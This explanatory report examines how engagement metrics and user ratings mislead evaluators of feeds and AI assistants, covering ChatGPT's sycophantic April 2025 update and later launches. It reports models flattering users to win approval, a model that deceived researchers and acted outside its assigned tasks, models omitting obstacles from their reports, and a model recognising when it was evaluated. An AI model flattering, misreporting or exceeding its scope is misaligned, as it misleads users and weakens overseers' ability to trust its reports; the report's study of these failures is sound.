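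These experiments do not isolate the effect of engagement, because the normal feeds also used many other signals, such as measures of quality. Return visits can also hide a large loss in value to users. In the example above, the more compulsive feed cuts the net value of a session from 4 to 1, but the user keeps coming back because 1 is still better than nothing. Visits fall only when the value drops below zero. Real users differ, so some would leave sooner, but a company could still do users a lot of harm before it noticed.

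Engagement data are also plentiful and cheap to collect. Meta says that likes and other interactions give Facebook billions of examples to learn from, but that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. Surveys reach only a small fraction of users and posts, but a platform can choose whom to ask at random, whereas a small share of users typically produces most of the likes and comments.

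What people say they want may also be aspirational. Someone might ask for more foreign news and then scroll past it every day. A feed that followed such requests exactly could be worthy and unread, and the simulated Twitter timeline never had to pass that test. (Survey answers have other weaknesses too, and a later section examines them.)

Some kinds of engagement are more informative than others. Workshop participants thought that actions requiring more time or effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were better signs that someone would keep using a platform. In 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by how long people watched as well as by clicks. Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported that more users stayed in the long run.

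The measured effect on engagement also depends on how long the test runs. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. Engagement over a long enough period may therefore track quality better than a typical launch test suggests.

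### Survey answers in feed ranking

Platforms have tried to combine behavioural and survey evidence by using a small number of survey answers to predict everyone else's. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video and trains a model to predict how others would answer. A 2019 paper from the company, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, describes using these predictions in ranking alongside predictions of behaviour. Facebook has asked people whether a post was worth their time, and Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) confirms that its feeds use both behaviour-based and survey-based predictions.

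Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Even a signal this weak can help when a platform applies it to millions of choices.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company uses survey answers to rank Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Meta asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video they have just watched matches their interests. It trains a small model to predict whether the rating will be favourable, using the main ranker's predictions of likes and other behaviour as inputs. It then moves videos with high predicted interest up the feed and those with low predicted interest down.

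When Meta's older rules of thumb labelled a video as a match for a user's interests, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. It also identified 66.1% of the videos that users said were a match, up from 45.4%.

In a Meta A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, although Meta does not define that measure. This suggests a platform can sometimes give people more of what they say they want without losing engagement. But Meta judged the change partly by the kind of survey answer it had trained the model to predict. Also, a video that matches someone's interests can still be a waste of their time.

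The choice of question matters a great deal. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three survey questions about recommended videos. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from users in 18 countries. One was whether the video matched the person's interests, another was whether it was worth their time, and the third was how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The paper tested whether each answer helped predict whether the person would come back to watch videos the next day.

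Without any survey answers, the model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83.0%. Accuracy was 78.2% with answers to the question about interests instead, and 78.0% with answers to the question about whether the video was worth the person's time. Neither of these last two results differed significantly from the accuracy without survey answers.

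Meta then adjusted its video ranking using predicted answers to the question about returning. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and likes by 0.17%, while reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. (These figures are described as percentage points in the paper's text but as percentage changes in its results table.) The fall in complaints is encouraging and much larger than the rise in sessions.

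Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-term value to users. Among the three questions they compared, Meta's best predictor of return visits was the one about returning, while answers about whether a video was worth people's time did not help at all. A company that chose survey questions by how well they predict return visits would drop the one that comes closest to asking whether users had benefited.

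## How far can users' own judgments be trusted?

Users know better than anyone whether a system was pleasant to use, and they can usually tell whether it answered a simple question. Their judgments are much less reliable on complex tasks, where they often can't see what is missing or wrong. They also tend to rate personal advice more highly when it takes their side. Researchers who use surveys to check clicks and offline scores therefore need to check the surveys too.

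### Satisfaction and success in search

In the 1970s, William Cooper proposed judging a retrieval system by how satisfied its users felt. Dagobert Soergel replied in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?* (1976) that it should be judged by how much it improved users' performance of their tasks.

Users can be satisfied with a search that missed important documents, because they may not know those documents exist. Yaşar Tonta's review of the early research, *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems*, mentions a health professional who searched MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, for evidence on a procedure. The search returned only records showing that the procedure was safe and missed the ones that reported deaths, so nothing in the results would have made the person dissatisfied.

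Tonta also describes a 1988 experiment in which professional searchers worked on real questions from 40 people. When the person who asked the question was very satisfied, the search was about 2.5 times as likely to have high precision, the share of retrieved items that are relevant. Satisfaction was not significantly related to recall, the share of all relevant items that the search found.

Users can also be dissatisfied with searches that retrieve many relevant documents. In a survey of about 900 MEDLINE users that Renata Tagliacozzo published in 1977, this seemed true of about 18%, according to Sanderson and colleagues. These users were not necessarily wrong, since a doctor who has already read every paper on the list learns nothing from the search. But Tagliacozzo also found that some people called MEDLINE "helpful" although their other answers showed that they had not found it particularly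 useful. She warned against inferring from a single response that a service had met someone's needs.

In a laboratory study of complex searches, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*, compared searchers' ratings of their own satisfaction with subject experts' judgments of whether they had succeeded. Searchers were satisfied but had failed in 28.3% of cases, and were dissatisfied but had succeeded in 12.0%, according to Matsumura's (2018) presentation of the paper to web engineers. Satisfaction and success therefore disagreed in about 40% of cases. If they had been unrelated, with half of the searches satisfying and half successful, they would have disagreed in 50%. The exact share depends on where the researchers drew the line between satisfied and dissatisfied, and between success and failure.

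People judge their own success more accurately on simple search tasks than on complex ones. In *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome* (2012), 41 of 53 people correctly judged how they had done on every simple task, but only 15 did so on every complex one. A single mistake excluded a person from either count. People can check a simple answer at a glance, but to judge a complex one they may need the knowledge they were searching for.

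### What else affects ratings

People judge what they get against what they expected. Someone who expects little from a library catalogue may be delighted by two useful books, while a specialist who expects more may be annoyed by 20. If a company's heavy advertising raises expectations for a new version of an assistant, users could rate it lower even though its answers have improved.

Extra effort can make users less satisfied even when they succeed. Some of Smith and Kantor's participants responded to poor results by typing more queries, but nobody asked them how satisfied they were. In *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), Sirotkin suggests that this extra work may explain why satisfaction and performance diverge. If he is right, some of the users counted as "unsatisfied successes" had good reason to be dissatisfied, because the tool made them work too hard.

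Mood may also affect users' judgments. *The Role of Subjective Factors in the Information Search Process* found that people who were happier before and during a search felt better afterwards, but had worse outcomes and were less satisfied. Asking people how they feel after a search is therefore a poor substitute for asking them about the search itself.

What people are rating depends on when they are asked. According to *Towards Designing Better Session Search Evaluation Metrics* (2018), satisfaction with a single query depends mainly on the most useful document the person clicked, while satisfaction with a whole session depends mainly on the most recent queries. A session that starts badly and ends well may therefore get a better rating than one with the same results in reverse order.

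Most users never give feedback. Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude, lets people give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, and says the ratings data probably contain too many very good and very bad conversations. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them leave a rating, while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied users do. The product would receive nine positive ratings and ten negative ones, a 47% approval rate, even though 90% of its users are satisfied. An A/B test removes this bias only if the two versions prompt the same kinds of people to respond.

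People may also object to a change because they are used to the old version. When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, hundreds of thousands of users joined protest groups. The company added privacy controls but kept the feed, and users later accepted it. Their acceptance doesn't prove the protesters wrong, since people also get used to things that are bad for them. But a survey in the first week would have measured users' shock at the change along with the quality of the feed. Repeating the survey after a few months, or asking new users who never saw the old version, helps separate the two.

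The rating scale can also distort results. *Evaluating End-User Services* (Ankeny, 1991) compared satisfaction with success among 600 untrained users of online search services. A simple yes-or-no question seemed to inflate the success rate, so Ankeny counted a search as successful only if the user had found exactly what they wanted, was fully satisfied and ticked none of ten reasons for dissatisfaction.

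On longer scales, the steps between ratings may not be equal. Liu and Han (2023), in *5 − 4 ≠ 4 − 3*, analysed 15,337 queries that users had rated from 1 to 5. The gap in behaviour and result quality between a 5 and a 4 was often not the same size as the gap between a 4 and a 3. An average treats these steps as equal, so two systems with the same average may not be equally satisfying. Users had also given 71% of the queries a 4 or a 5, which leaves little room for a better system to score higher.

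### Agreement and flattery

These problems also affect AI assistants, which give advice on matters where users have a stake in the answer. An assistant can earn a higher rating by telling users they are right. This tendency to agree with or flatter users is called sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to ChatGPT because of it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often AI models side with users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every case. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

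The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of one of four such posts and read an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum that the writer was in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

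Participants then answered questions about the conflict and the AI, mostly on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was with the agreeing AI than with the disagreeing one:

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
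| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

A developer who chose between the two versions by user ratings would pick the one that made people more certain of themselves and less willing to make amends. Participants seemed unaware of the slant. They described the AI as objective or fair about as often when it agreed with them as when it didn't.

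Because the experiments assigned versions at random, they are strong evidence that agreement raises ratings, but they are weaker evidence that it harms people. Both compared an AI that took the person's side with one that took the other side, so they can't show how either would compare with a balanced answer or no AI at all. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions, which people do not always act on. In the first experiment, the forum's verdict is some reason to think the agreeing AI was wrong. The real conflicts in the second had no such verdict, and some of those participants may have been right not to apologise.

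### Ratings of disempowering conversations

In a related Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might weaken a person's autonomy because Claude confirmed a false belief, made a moral judgment on the person's behalf, or took over a personal decision, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner.

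Severe cases were rare. The software flagged a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgments in one in 2,100 and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder forms of each appeared in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. People usually asked for this guidance themselves, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and seldom challenged the answer.

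To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Ratings were below average, however, when the text suggested that people had been harmed by acting against their values or adopting judgments that were not their own. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But people who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. They didn't know they had been misled, so they had no reason to complain.

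The low ratings after regretted actions are less informative than they look, because the software often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret and so selected unhappy people. The high ratings are also limited evidence, because a thumbs-up covers the whole conversation and no one saw how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who liked Claude's warmth might have liked it just as much with a warning attached.

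Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the model to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used the model to select the best. This selection made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The reward model therefore did not clearly show the bias found in users' thumbs-ups, but it did little to discourage such answers either.

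### Felt and measured productivity

People can also misjudge an assistant's value even when nobody is flattering them and they know the work well. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

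Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers' estimates were little better after they finished the work, probably because they did each task only once. A developer who spent two hours on a bug with AI never found out how long the bug would have taken without it. AI may also have made the work feel easier. If so, the developers might have had good reason to like it even though it slowed them down. With only 16 developers, the trial is a poor guide to how large such errors usually are, but it shows that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

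METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true savings were likely larger. Today's tools are much stronger than those in either trial, so the results don't show how much time developers save now.

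In the first trial, developers' opinions were misleading. In the second, their preference for AI kept some tasks out of the experiment, which distorted the measurement. A company that tests a popular assistant by taking it away from some users may have the same problem.

### Asking later, asking with the facts, and asking experts

An evaluator who doubts an immediate rating can ask the user again later, ask after revealing the relevant facts, or ask an expert. Each of these corrects a different error:

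| Judgment | Error it can correct | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User's immediate rating | Mistaking clicks or time spent for approval | The user hasn't seen the consequences |
| User's later rating | Approval of advice that turned out badly | The user may forget, stop responding or never discover the problem |
| User's rating after learning the facts | Approval based on a false belief | The evaluator may choose or present the facts unfairly |
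| Expert's rating | Errors that the user lacks the knowledge to notice | The expert may not know what the user wanted |

The traveller from the first section finds last year's timetable and is satisfied until the train has gone. A survey the next day would catch this error. If the traveller had changed plans and taken a taxi, the survey would miss it, but the evaluator could show the traveller the current timetable and ask again. A railway employee could spot the mistake without asking the traveller.

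With personal advice, waiting before asking for ratings may not be enough. The people in Anthropic's data who had adopted false beliefs might have approved of their conversations for months. Telling them the facts before asking for a rating would be a better test, although some might reject the correction. Cheng and colleagues told participants at the end of each session whether they had been assigned an agreeing or a disagreeing AI, but only after collecting the ratings. Asking for a second rating at that point would have shown whether people still preferred agreement once they knew the researchers had arranged it.

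Experts are most useful on questions with a correct answer that they can check against evidence, as in medicine or law. They are less useful on questions of tone or taste. Even on relevance, Scholer found that searchers and trained assessors can apply different standards. An expert who grades an answer as thorough may also overlook that the user had two minutes to read it. It therefore makes sense for experts to check the facts in an assistant's answer and for users to judge whether it was clear and met their need.

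### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

Someone who likes an answer may not want a researcher to decide that they shouldn't. People choose friends who take their side, and they often want comfort more than criticism. An evaluator who discounts their ratings may be imposing different values. The Reddit forum's verdicts, for example, reflect the moral views of the people who vote there. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their own values, and that an assistant which substitutes its judgment for a person's may disempower that person even if it means well. They also say that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

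The objection is strongest when the disagreement is about values and much weaker when the user has made a factual mistake. The traveller wanted to catch a train, so checking the timetable serves the traveller's goal. The same can be true of advice. Many people who ask an assistant whether they were wrong want an outside opinion, and participants who called the agreeing AI "objective" apparently believed they had received one. Telling these participants how the AI was instructed and then asking them again would leave the decision with them.

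A user's ratings also affect other people, because developers train assistants on them and votes on public leaderboards influence which models people choose. If one person's approval of flattery makes the assistant more flattering for everyone, discounting that rating doesn't take away anything the person is entitled to. Those who want unconditional support could still ask for it.

This reply doesn't justify overruling someone who knows the facts and still prefers the agreeable answer. If the answer affects only that person, the evaluator has little basis for calling the preference a mistake. In a quarrel, though, the answer also affects the other person, who may be owed an apology and doesn't rate the conversation.

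## Why did good test results not stop the April 2025 ChatGPT update?

OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, and the users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some of its own testers were uneasy, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. Three days after completing the rollout, it began to withdraw it.

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version praised nearly everything. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential, according to a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that ChatGPT found nothing wrong when another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley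 by sacrificing three cows and two cats. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How the update combined reward signals

To build an assistant, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write answers that score well on several reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model.

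The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data probably made the model even more flattering.

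A signal can lose influence even if its scores don't change. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. The company then adds two signals, A and B, which both score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not give the real weights or explain what its primary signal measures.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of A | Weight of B | Candid answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
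|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours the candid answer when only one of the new signals is added, but it favours the flattering answer when both are. This matters because OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then merges them into one model. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI evaluated the merged model before launch but did not test it for flattery.

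### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI stated as fact that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, and that the update included the thumbs signal along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. It was more tentative about how these changes produced the flattery, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and writing that the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

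The most obvious test of this explanation would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions. Neither of OpenAI's public accounts describes such an experiment. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is the more definite of the two and says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, likewise report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

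The new thumbs signal is unlikely to be the whole cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the previous version, from late March. If OpenAI introduced the signal only in April, something else must have made the March version flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of that name, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently not trained on this data before, since it had collected it for a couple of years. But in its first account, OpenAI mentioned thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may have used the data in some other way.

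### The launch checks

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions, according to the Times |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Positive |
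| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test of whether the model followed that rule. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process. Researchers had known about the risk for years. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described "sycophant" models in 2021, and Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. An evaluator can run such a test without live users by submitting the same weak essay twice, once as its proud author and once as a sceptical reader, and checking whether the model's assessment changes.

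Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers warned about the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results.

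OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of its testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, because experts' hunches about a change are often wrong, but the testers had noticed something that the ratings did not measure.

The A/B test was also less independent of the model's training than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used them as one of the test's metrics. If training had taught the model to win approval with flattery, the same flattery would have improved its test results. Meta's test of its Reels ranking had a similar weakness.

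OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained on social media, and many posted screenshots of the model's replies. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

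The Times identifies this earlier version as the one from late March, which was also too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names a version from November 2024. The Times account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with employees and fits Altman's remark about the last couple of updates. If the Times is right, the rollback reduced the flattery but did not remove it.

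### Return visits

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that when OpenAI began tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to some of its users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's accounts of the update don't mention return visits, although the longer one lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measure.

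The evidence does not quite establish that management approved the update to prioritise engagement, which is how The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the Times report. Users preferred HH's answers and were also more likely to return, so OpenAI could have chosen it for either reason.

OpenAI says people return to ChatGPT because it is useful to them. This is often true, but the company already had some reason to doubt it. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it harmed them, but it does show that heavy use is not good evidence that someone is doing well.

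The findings appeared in March 2025, a month before the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI put the idea off for months.

### When users approve of the worse version

Search engines also launch changes that do well in offline tests and then disappoint people, but users can usually reveal the problem. Bing's users would surely have complained about the bug that raised its revenue if asked, and Twitter's users did express doubts about its choice of political tweets when researchers asked them.

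OpenAI had in effect asked its users which version they preferred, and they chose the flattering one, known as HH. Short-term approval was therefore a misleading measure of quality, as were the offline metrics. Counting sessions per user, the remedy Kohavi and colleagues adopted at Bing, might not have helped either, because users of HH were more likely to come back.

The many people who objected once everyone had the update may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and OpenAI published no survey of the rest, so most people may have continued to like the model. People may also have objected because flattery is easier to recognise when they can compare answers. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may believe it until they see a screenshot of the same praise for soggy cereal. In a small A/B test, few users would have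 seen anyone else's answers.

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Even if all seven gave a thumbs-down, the average would barely change. Someone whose delusions the model had confirmed might well give a thumbs-up.

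The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the possible harm from an overly agreeable assistant goes well beyond irritation, but they don't measure the effect of the April update, which was available for only a few days.

### Promised changes and the switch to GPT-5

In its first account of the update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That measure would still miss bad advice that users never recognise as bad.

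OpenAI's promises in its second account address what went wrong more directly. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, invite volunteers to try some models early, and publish the known limitations of every update.

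In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, a team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

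Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and the company let people choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The same month, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The goals in an accompanying memo included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

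The complaints in April and August came only from people who chose to complain, so we can't infer from either wave what most users thought. Some of the objections to GPT-5 may have come from people who were used to GPT-4o, as with the protests against Facebook's News Feed. Others probably reflected a real loss, because people can reasonably want an assistant to be warm. A warm assistant can still tell someone that a business plan will fail, so OpenAI could offer a friendlier personality without bringing back the flattery, provided it tests each personality for sycophancy. A target for daily users makes this harder, because HH would have helped OpenAI meet it.

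### How OpenAI tested later releases

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, a head of safety at OpenAI, said that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

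This is good evidence that OpenAI will now block a launch because of a model's behaviour, as it had promised. But the decision was easier than the one in April 2025, because this time the company had test results against the model, not only its testers' impressions.

The range of tests has grown too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the predecessor, covers whether the model deceives users about its coding work, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, and how it handles simulated conversations about mental health. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research ran their own alignment tests.

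OpenAI also rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new version warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should instead consider how a user might respond if they had relevant information, saw consequences they had overlooked or had more time to think. For example, if someone might later regret sending an angry email, the model can say so but should leave the decision to them.

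This is close to asking for considered judgment instead of a quick rating, and also guards against an assistant that overrules people for their own good. But the earlier Spec also discouraged sycophancy and did not prevent the April update. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

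The next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Users who don't know what is wrong can give such responses a good rating, as they can with flattery.

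The tests may be getting less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a system card finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than it does with users. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, but they could also mean that behaviour has stayed the same.

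User reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were almost the reverse of those in OpenAI's 2025 A/B test. The model did very well on benchmarks, but *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected feedback that was mostly negative. People found the model brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with". The feedback did not come from a representative survey, so it can't show how common these complaints are.

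## Do benchmark scores and head-to-head votes show that an assistant helps people?

Benchmark scores measure what an assistant can do by itself, and votes show which of two answers people like better. Neither is strong evidence that people will do better with the assistant's help. In one large experiment, three AI models working alone named a relevant medical condition in about 95% of cases. Members of the public who consulted the same models named one in about a third of cases, a lower rate than among people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Benchmark gains lead to better results more reliably when the AI does the whole job, or when the user knows enough to ask good questions and check the answers.

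A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers can run it on every new model without involving users, so it is an offline metric for assistants, much as a test collection is for search engines. The scoring can be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI had newly reviewed eight benchmarks, of which it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to decide on the other four.

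### The Oxford study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each. The options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

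The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups had to consult an AI model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Participants chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The first two columns below show how often each model named at least one relevant condition, alone and in conversation with participants. The last column shows how often each model chose the right response alone.

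| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right response, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In each of the three AI groups, at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to roughly 45% of answers. Participants chose the right response about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

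People left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of it, and in nine of those 16 the user never mentioned any further symptoms. People also often didn't take up correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

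The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

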